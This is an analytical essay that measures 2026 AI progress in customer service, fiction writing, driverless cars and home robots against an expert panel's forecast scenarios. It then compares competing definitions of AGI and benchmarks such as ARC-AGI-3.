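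Either side could cite Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In July 2025 it announced that a voice bot would replace 45 support workers. Calls then rose instead of falling, and a month later the bank called the decision a mistake and offered the workers their jobs back. By July 2026, though, it had shed hundreds of chat support workers, many of them contractors at a call centre outside Johannesburg, as it added AI. The bank also said it had added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres in six months.

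Such reversals are fairly common. In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32% said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for the same role. The survey covered all kinds of jobs, not only customer service. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that the most common reason for rehiring was that AI couldn't replace employees' knowledge of the organisation.

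IKEA's chatbot was handling 47% of enquiries by 2023, and many of the other customers wanted help designing rooms. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026) describes how the main IKEA franchisee retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as remote design consultants. A count of automated enquiries wouldn't have shown this demand, because the call centre hadn't been selling design help.

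### Which customer service thresholds AI has met

In customer service, AI has probably reached the level described in the slow scenario, at least in companies where most enquiries are routine. It is still unclear whether AI resolves most complaints, because the published figures mix complaints with simple questions.

The moderate scenario is harder to judge because it depends on how far companies could replace staff with AI, not on how far they have. Dukaan's example suggests that a small company can replace nearly its whole customer service team. None of the large companies in these examples has done so, but some may be keeping people out of caution or because the law requires it. Such requirements can limit adoption however good the AI is. For example, PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, when a customer asks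 for a person, companies in California must try to connect them within 15 minutes or call back.

The moderate scenario also leaves out customers who object to AI in principle, but there may be fewer of them than complaints about chatbots suggest. Tangermann (2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent*. More than half said they had tried to get past a chatbot, but about 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. So most of them seem to object to bad service rather than to AI. However, the poll's sponsor sells AI agents, and people may be less patient with a real chatbot than they expect to be.

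AI has not reached the rapid scenario for customer service, in which no human agent does better. Microsoft and Klarna still send their hardest cases to people, which would make little sense if AI handled those cases at least as well.

### Novels: a good page and a good book

AI can now easily fill 300 pages. The romance writer Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel as Coral Hart urges authors to keep AI use quiet* (2026). That is more than one every two days. Hart publishes the books herself, so they show how fast AI can help produce novel-length text, but not whether a publisher would accept it.

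The quality of short passages is easier to measure than that of whole novels. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and three AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The 159 judges, some expert writers and others ordinary readers, compared pairs of passages without knowing which was human. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrower one for quality.

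AI can write a page that experts prefer to a trained writer's if it has a great author's complete works to imitate. A novelist has to sustain a voice and a plot without copying another author, and a 450-word passage can't show whether AI can do that.

A short test would miss some of the flaws readers found in the horror novel *Shy Girl*, whose US release Hachette cancelled in March 2026 after allegations that AI had written much of it. Readers noticed that the words "sharp" and "sharply" appear 159 times in 247 pages, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. A 450-word passage would contain the word about once, which would not seem strange. The New York Times also found gaps in the book's logic, and a detection program classified 78% of the text as AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*. The author, Mia Ballard, denies using AI and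 says that an acquaintance who edited the book did.

### Could AI write a novel that a publisher would release?

*Shy Girl* came out in Britain before the allegations. Fourteen American publishers bid for another disputed novel, Jerry Falade's *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, which won a deal worth more than $2 million. The deal collapsed when Falade's agents said they couldn't verify that he had written the whole book, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*. Falade denies the accusation and says he used AI only for research.

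What these books show about AI depends on how much of them AI wrote, which is disputed. If AI wrote most of Falade's novel, it can already produce a draft that major publishers compete to buy, which would meet or nearly meet the moderate scenario's threshold. If Falade is telling the truth, the book shows only that publishers can't tell who wrote a manuscript.

Detection software can't settle such cases. A program that wrongly flags only 1% of human-written books would still flag about ten out of every 1,000. One detector flagged *Daggermouth*, a bestselling romance, but its author denies using AI to write it. Simon & Schuster has stood by the author, partly because such programs produce false positives.

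The Week cites research that found AI-generated text in 23% of books from 2023 sold on Amazon and in about half of those from 2025. These figures don't measure AI's ability to write a novel either, because they include non-fiction and a book can contain AI-generated text without being mostly the work of AI.

There is even less evidence about how much of a prize-winning novel AI can write. The Canadian publisher Les Éditions du Boréal dropped the author of a prize-winning novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, after an outside analysis found traces of AI software in some of the files. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports that the publisher couldn't establish how the author had used AI and thought there might never be a definite answer. Such traces might come from a program that corrected the spelling or one that wrote whole chapters.

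AI can probably write respectable short stories, which is the slow scenario's standard, since it can compete with trained writers over a page. No one knows whether it has reached the moderate scenario. Publishers could test this by giving editors unlabeled 100,000-word drafts, some by humans and some by AI, and recording how much editing each needs. None of these cases shows that AI has reached the rapid scenario, in which a single AI agent writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer or Booker Prize.

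Publishers might have good reason to reject an AI-generated novel that met the moderate standard, even if they would have bought the same book from a human author. Purely AI-generated text has no copyright protection, so a publisher could do little to stop competitors from copying it.

### Driverless cars

Driving is the physical work that AI does best. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week in American cities, about twice as many as in April 2025. In more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

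That is a large improvement but still far from the rapid scenario, in which cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers. If human drivers had 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, Waymo's cars would have about 180 and the rapid scenario's cars would have one. Driverless cars may never reach that rate while they share the road with human drivers, who can hit them even when they are stopped at a red light.

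Waymo's cars also still fail in situations that most people could handle. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

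An average driver knows to stop when the police block the road, even if the lanes behind them look clear. The moderate scenario requires a car that can go anywhere such a driver can. The freeway incidents are stronger evidence that cars fall short of this than the crash figures are that they meet it, because a car can be much safer than people on the roads it uses and still be unable to use all the roads that people do.

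Driving therefore still fits the slow scenario, though on city streets it is close to that scenario's upper end. Waymo's crash statistics don't show how its cars would perform on roads or in weather where they don't operate.

Use of driverless cars is also growing more slowly than experts expected. The median expert in the survey by Murphy and colleagues predicted that they would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. Their share was about 0.27% when Waymo gave 250,000 rides a week, so it is now roughly 0.5% if the market hasn't grown. If rides keep doubling every 19 months, their share won't reach 20% until about 2035. Waymo could speed this up by building more cars, even if the cars drove no better.

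### Household robots

The home robot NEO shows how much harder housework is for AI. Its maker, 1X, sells it for folding laundry, tidying shelves and putting away dishes, at a price of $20,000 or $499 a month. When the Wall Street Journal tested it for a day in October 2025, it didn't complete any task by itself, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement.

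SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes a test of 1X's robot NEO. Even with a person controlling it, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The article reports that the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic chores on their own. For anything a robot hasn't learned, its owner can book a session with a 1X employee who steers it remotely. Cooking is blocked altogether at first.

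AI didn't cause the slow test results, because a person was controlling NEO remotely. The robot's body and the remote controls limit its speed, so a better AI model alone wouldn't make NEO as quick as a person. 1X has been improving the hardware, and NEO's newer hands can sense touch and control their grip. But Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs to work reliably on its own before it can handle everyday chores.

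According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, 1X's robot NEO probably couldn't do tasks longer than about 30 seconds on its own in early 2026. The Chinese company Unitree also tells customers that people will have to control its robots remotely for most tasks. In 1X's demonstration videos, NEO carries a cup to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts away dishes by itself. But companies choose which attempts to show, so the videos don't show how often the robot fails.

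AI has therefore not shown that it meets even the slow scenario for household robots, which allows a robot to be slow and to need "occasional human guidance" while it makes coffee and handles the dishwasher. Steering the robot through the whole task is much more than occasional guidance. The moderate and rapid scenarios, in which robots work in any home without help, are much further away.

Progress in office work has so far carried over poorly to housework. Between the autumn of 2025 and November 2026, the longest time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks rose from about two hours to as much as 27 hours, while the home robot NEO went from needing a person for everything to doing simple chores alone. Driverless cars are consistent with this, because Waymo spent many years developing a system for driving, and that system can't do housework.

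Part of the problem is a lack of data. Language models could learn from an enormous amount of text people had already written, but nobody had recorded millions of hours of robots doing housework. 1X uses its remote sessions to collect these recordings, and each home adds different cupboards, cups and floors. If data is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once thousands of homes have them. But the robot was clumsy in the test even with a human operating it, which suggests that robots will also need better bodies.

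## What definitions of general intelligence require

Most definitions of AGI cover only mental work, so AI could meet them even if robots still couldn't unload a dishwasher. The definitions have little else in common, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which lists more than a dozen proposed tests, notes that no test is generally accepted among researchers. One of those listed, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Robots in LEAP's moderate scenario would pass it.

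Each of the best-known definitions of general intelligence is based on how much work AI can do, how broad its mental abilities are, or how well it learns.

### OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* identifies two requirements in this definition. AI must be good at many kinds of work, and it must work without a person directing every step. The definition also requires AI to do better than people.

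The charter gives no way to measure "most". It doesn't exclude physical work, limit the cost, or specify whether AI must beat the average worker or the best one. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

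Suppose an AI does 60% of the tasks in every office job better than people do. For the clinic-software engineer, those tasks could be writing and reviewing code, which take 24 of her 40 hours. Whether this AI meets the charter's definition depends on whether it must outperform people at more than half of tasks or at more than half of whole jobs.

| What someone counts | The AI's share | Most? |
|---|---|---|
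| Tasks in office jobs | 60% | Yes |
| All paid work, if office jobs earn two-thirds of all pay | 40% | No |
| Jobs that AI can do completely | 0% | No |

If physical work counts, this AI would do most of the work only if office jobs accounted for more than five-sixths of all pay. If a person has to hand over each task and check the result, the AI isn't highly autonomous, so it doesn't meet the definition, however work is counted.

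Current models are closer to this imaginary AI than they might seem. Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its successor scored 5.2 points higher. But a test includes only some tasks from some jobs. On AutomationBench, which tests whether AI can automate entire multi-step workflows, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%.

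AI in LEAP's slow scenario clearly doesn't meet the charter's definition, because people still do most work better, while AI in the rapid scenario clearly does. The moderate scenario could be judged either way. AI does almost every freelance software job of up to five days and could run a call centre, but longer projects still need people, and much of AI's work is only as good as a professional's.

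### LEAP's definition: 90% of the tasks in every office occupation

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a much more exact definition in spring 2026. Under it, AGI is a commercially available AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system can qualify even if running it costs up to five times as much as equivalent human labour.

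The 60% AI fails this test in every occupation. An AI that did every task in all but one office occupation, and 85% of the tasks in that one, would fail it too. The requirement that the AI be "commercially available" also excludes AI companies' internal models, including the one that found the new algorithm for 3-SAT.

No human would pass either, since nobody outperforms nine in ten accountants, nine in ten lawyers and nine in ten programmers. LEAP's definition therefore requires far more breadth than any human has. Yet AI could meet it without fully replacing any worker. If AI did 90% of the engineer's week, she would still have four hours of work left, perhaps explaining to a clinic why its bookings disappeared.

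A footnote to the institute's summary gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This requires better performance than the main definition, but on a narrower range of tasks. An AI that outperformed every accountant and programmer but was very bad at diplomacy might meet the footnote's definition but would fail the main one.

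The panel forecast whether more than half of its members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The experts then forecast when it would happen, assuming it did, so the probability they gave for any date has to be multiplied by 80% to get the overall probability.

| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
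| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall figures are approximate, because they combine medians from separate questions. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the LEAP panel's expectations for 2030. In February 2026 its median expert gave a 20% chance that a panel would most often choose the rapid scenario at the end of 2030. If rapid progress guaranteed AGI, AGI would be at least 20% likely by the end of 2030, but the later forecasts don't reach 20% until 2039.

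The panelists may reasonably think that AI could match the rapid scenario and still fall short of AGI. The scenario describes a few dozen impressive examples and only has to be the best match, while the definition covers every office occupation and allows no exceptions. It is also possible that few panelists compared their two answers.

AI doesn't meet LEAP's definition in the slow and moderate scenarios, because a competent assistant or a publishable first draft is well below the 90th percentile. It probably does in the rapid scenario, if the examples are typical of other office work and one product on the market can do all of that work.

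### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's framework, *Levels of AGI* (2023), rates AI separately on generality, from narrow to general, and on performance, instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
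| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Rating generality separately from performance prevents a common confusion between the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks the first large language models were already general, although they could barely form a sentence. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. DeepMind's framework classifies AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI".

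The framework rates what AI could do, not how widely people use it. It covers mental tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) says a general system is Competent if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. The 60% AI would therefore count as Competent AGI if the tasks it does well include learning, although it fails LEAP's definition in every occupation.

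That paper rates the systems of about 2024 as Emerging. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as the hired professional on 41% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which is just short of most. But those projects average 25 hours, and most tasks at work are much shorter. Competent is therefore a defensible but hardly secure rating for the best models of late 2026.

A firmer rating would need an agreed list of tasks and good data on how well people do them. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests don't cover the whole of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of mental abilities to fill the gap.

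By these levels, AI in the slow scenario looks like Emerging AGI, with Competent performance on short, well-defined tasks. In the moderate scenario, it is probably Competent AGI. In the rapid scenario, it is Superhuman at freelance programming and customer service, and at least Expert overall if it performs similarly on the other office work.

### A profile of ten mental abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human mental tests, and adapt those tests for AI. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

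| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

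In August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed GPT-5's 57% as its newest score. GPT-5 was several generations old by then, so the total is weak evidence about current models. Better mathematics can't raise it, though, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics. Those points cover what an educated adult knows, so an AI that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis gets no extra points.

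The zero for storing memories matters more. Storing memories means learning something from recent experience and keeping it, as the engineer does when she remembers that one large clinic turned off its reminders. AI can partly make up for lacking this ability by writing notes and reading them later. An employer wouldn't care how the AI remembered the clinic, but Hendrycks and colleagues do, because they want to test the underlying ability rather than workarounds.

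*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the ten scores, because strength in one ability then hides weakness in another. People with a severe deficit in one ability usually have trouble in ordinary life, however good the others are. The paper uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, $p$:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

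Here $x_i$ is the share of the available points that AI gets for ability $i$. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. Lower values of $p$ penalise uneven scores more. At $p = 0.5$ GPT-5 scores 49%, and as $p$ approaches 0 its score falls to 0, because of the missing memory. The choice of average affects how close GPT-5 seems to AGI, but not whether AI has reached it, since each of these averages is 100% only when all ten abilities are.

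It is less clear whether AI must act on its own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves open whether doing well when prompted is enough. A system that answers every test question perfectly but never starts anything by itself could be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues but fail the charter's requirement of high autonomy.

LEAP's scenarios are a poor guide to this profile because they describe products rather than abilities. The slow scenario's AI loses track of the plot over the length of a novel, which suggests that it would lose points for memory. The rapid scenario's AI, which runs a publishing house, needs some way to remember last month's decisions, but a good filing system might be enough. The profile also describes a single system, whereas the scenarios mostly don't require one.

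### Learning new skills: Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by its skill at particular tasks, which a developer can produce with enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

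The 60% AI might fail this requirement completely. If its developer had trained it separately on each of those tasks, it would be useless whenever a job changed. The 60% figure would be the same if the AI had instead learned the tasks by watching people for a week.

For the same reason, none of LEAP's scenarios shows whether AI meets Chollet's definition. They list what AI can do, but not how much practice it needed. The rapid scenario gives the best hint, because its automated researchers finish years of work in weeks and would presumably have to learn things that nobody could have put in their training data.

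Taken literally, "any skill" includes folding laundry. Under this definition, the home robot NEO's troubles would be evidence that AGI has not been reached, though they are irrelevant to LEAP's definition.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave intelligence a mathematical definition in 2007. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, describe it in words as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. The formula is

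$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
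- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's intelligence.

The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it has to find out by acting, and an agent that learns quickly has more time to collect rewards. The measure therefore depends on how well the agent learns rather than on any fixed list of skills.

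The weights favour simple environments. Suppose there are only two environments, one with a 2-bit program and a weight of 1/4, and the other with a 4-bit program and a weight of 1/16. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second scores 0.2375. An agent with expected rewards of 0.5 in the first and 1, the maximum, in the second scores only 0.1875, although it does better in the more complex environment. A realistic simulation of an accountant's office would need an enormously long program, so on its own it would hardly affect any agent's score.

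Nobody can calculate the full score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. The weights also depend on the programming language. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the measure only to define progress as an increase in an agent's hypothetical score over all computable tasks or some other very broad set. The formula also sets no minimum score for AGI, so it can't determine which of LEAP's scenarios qualify.

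### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the infinite set with 135 small video games, 110 of which are private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so they have to experiment, work out how to win, and use that knowledge on later, harder levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games.

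The score depends on how many moves a player takes. If a typical successful person needs $h$ moves for a level and AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes ten times as many moves as the person scores 1%. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. An AI that finished all five levels but took twice as many moves as people would score 25%. One that matched people on the first four and never solved the last would score 67%. An AI that learned the games can therefore still get a low score if it learned them slowly.

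ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. Each game is therefore within human reach, but an average person would not necessarily score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the easier public games.

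No leading model reached 1% in March 2026. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the November figures.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
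| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists high scores for other companies' models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Those scores probably came from adapted setups too, since GPT-6.2's 100% on the same list did.

### Why the setup changes the score

In the standard setup, the model loses its private reasoning after every move. It keeps only the notes it wrote in its replies, and when the record gets too long, the oldest part disappears. This is like a chess game where a new player takes over for each move. Each player can read the recent moves and some notes, but has to work out the plan again.

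The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI found that, without any change to the model, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to a sixth.

GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost about $24,200 in the standard setup and $4,100 in the adapted one. If the cheaper run covered the usual 55 semi-private games, it cost about $75 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $18 for each game they finished.

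A setup designed for particular games can give a model unfair help. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a setup that researchers at Duke built, but it scored 0% on another game with or without that setup. The success on the first game came largely from the people who designed the setup. By contrast, OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games, and anyone who uses its programming interface can turn them on. Chollet accepts such general settings if testers report them and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

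The 100% score better measures whether GPT-6.2 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The 70.3% score is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should manage without the adapted setup.

In ARC Prize's games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before releasing the games, ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even on games the AI could solve.

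How efficiently AI learns depends on whether the measure includes its training. Measured from the first move of a new game, GPT-6 Astra learned faster than people, but it had already been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who popularised the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading.

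Developers might also have trained their models on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize suspects that they did this with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour numbering without being given it. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible.

ARC Prize doesn't consider GPT-6 Astra to be AGI, and warned from the beginning that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove that a system was. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the work of a researcher who has to decide whether a question is worth six months. AI did much worse when Epoch AI asked it to invent a training method. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that AI can learn efficiently, but only weak evidence that it can learn every skill.

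### Why the definitions disagree

A product made up of 20,000 narrow programs, each trained for a single office task, could meet LEAP's definition. It would fail Chollet's, because if the tax rules changed, the accounting programs would be useless until the developer trained new ones.

A bright 18-year-old is the reverse case. She could learn almost any office job, which is all that Chollet's definition requires, but she wouldn't do any of them as well as a professional on her first day.

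Hendrycks and colleagues leave specialised professional knowledge and physical skill out of their definition. They say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and they don't offer their score as a prediction of automation. An AI with all 100 points might still need months of training before it could prepare a company's accounts.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to all economic definitions of AGI because the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. This is a fair objection to the name, but LEAP's definition is more useful than a score on unfamiliar games to someone who wants to know what will happen to office jobs.

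The verdicts below assume that each scenario's examples are typical of similar work. Where a definition requires a single system, they also assume that one system can do all of a scenario's examples.

| Definition | AI that does 60% of the tasks in every office job | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Only if physical work doesn't count and the AI works alone | No | Depends on the meaning of "most" | Yes |
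| LEAP's AGI question | No | No | No | Probably, if it is on the market |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Competent, if it can also learn | Emerging | Probably Competent | At least Expert |
| Profile of ten abilities | Unknown | Probably not | Unknown | Likely, but not certain |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Plausible, but the scenario doesn't settle it |
| Legg and Hutter's measure | No pass mark | No pass mark | No pass mark | No pass mark |

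## Does automating tasks across many jobs amount to general intelligence?

In November 2025 Benjamin Tereick asked Yarrow Bouchard which part of LEAP's slow scenario seemed least plausible by 2030, since most of it looked to him close to what AI could already do. Bouchard replied that in that scenario AI would largely automate the work of research assistants, software engineers, customer service agents, novelists, musicians, personal assistants and travel agents. AI that could do all this seemed to Bouchard to be AGI or something close to it.

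In the discussion under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Tereick answered that he took the scenario to mean AI doing "some of the tasks required by these jobs" without fully replacing the people in them. He thought this was the defining feature of slow progress.

Tereick describes the scenario more accurately. In the scenario, AI does about half of the day-long freelance software jobs, writes novels that need heavy rewriting, and helps a customer service team that still exists. But this doesn't refute Bouchard, because someone who could do half the work of a programmer, a composer and a travel agent would have a remarkably general mind, even if she couldn't replace any of the three.

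Bouchard's inference has three premises:

1. AI does tasks in many unlike occupations.
2. Competence across such unlike work requires general ability.
3. General ability at that level is AGI.

The conclusion follows only if the terms keep the same meaning throughout the argument. If "does tasks" means something easy in the first premise, the second premise is true only if doing something that easy is enough for general ability.

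### How much AI has to do, and how reliably

The first premise is true in a weak sense, because by late 2026 AI was writing code, resolving complaints and composing songs. But many occupations can share the same few tasks. Suppose AI can only summarise documents, draft messages, translate, fill in forms and write simple code. If 800 of 1,000 occupations include at least one of these, AI can do tasks in all 800 with only five abilities. Bouchard's seven occupations are better evidence of breadth than those 800, since writing a song has little in common with settling a complaint or booking a hotel.

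People also disagree about the share of tasks that AI can do. According to R&D World, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that new models had gone from doing about 20% of "your tasks" to about 80%. His figures were an impression, and they can't describe longer research work done without help, because six months later OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them.

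The answer also depends on how reliable the AI must be. Bouchard later suggested that people talk past each other because some have in mind AI that succeeds 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, and others AI that succeeds as often as people do, perhaps 99.9% or 99.999% of the time. An assistant who makes 20 bookings a week would get about one wrong every week at 95%, one a year at 99.9%, and one a century at 99.999%. An employer would dismiss an assistant who was right only 95% of the time, but no employer expects 99.999% from a human assistant, so it would be unfair to require it of AI.

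Completing a task doesn't always show that AI has taken over the work. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, the model finished the job, but Halperin had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". A test that records only the outcome would count this as a success.

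It also matters whether a scenario's examples stand for thousands of similar tasks, and that depends on how somebody chose them. If AI can do a share $p$ of all tasks, its chance of completing 20 tasks drawn at random is

$$p^{20}$$

With $p$ at 86%, the chance of completing all 20 tasks is about 5%. So AI that completes all 20 can probably do at least 86% of the tasks on the list they came from. If a company picked the 20 tasks for a demonstration, the same result shows only that AI can do those 20. LEAP's examples are neither a random sample nor a company's demonstration. Murphy and colleagues wrote them to help panelists picture a level of progress, and panelists have to imagine the rest.

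A random sample would also provide little evidence about work that isn't on the list. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argued in July 2026 that the gap between clean and messy work was one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure it with simulated vending machines, and with a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The experiments are odd, as Wiblin admits, but they include the interruptions and partly explained problems that most tests leave out.

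The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first premise, that AI does some tasks well in many occupations that have little in common. It doesn't yet show that AI does most of the tasks in most office jobs as dependably as the people who hold them. That stronger premise would make the rest of the argument easy.

### Frozen skills

The second premise is close to common sense when applied to people. Nobody has time to learn programming, composing and travel planning as three unrelated skills, so someone who can do all three must be good at learning. But a developer with enough data and computing power could train an AI on each skill separately.

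Bouchard had made this objection earlier the same month in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (2025), arguing that a generally intelligent system has to learn new things quickly from only a few examples, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills is no substitute. The main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated a large set of human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional plays 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of play in total. Even then, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast.

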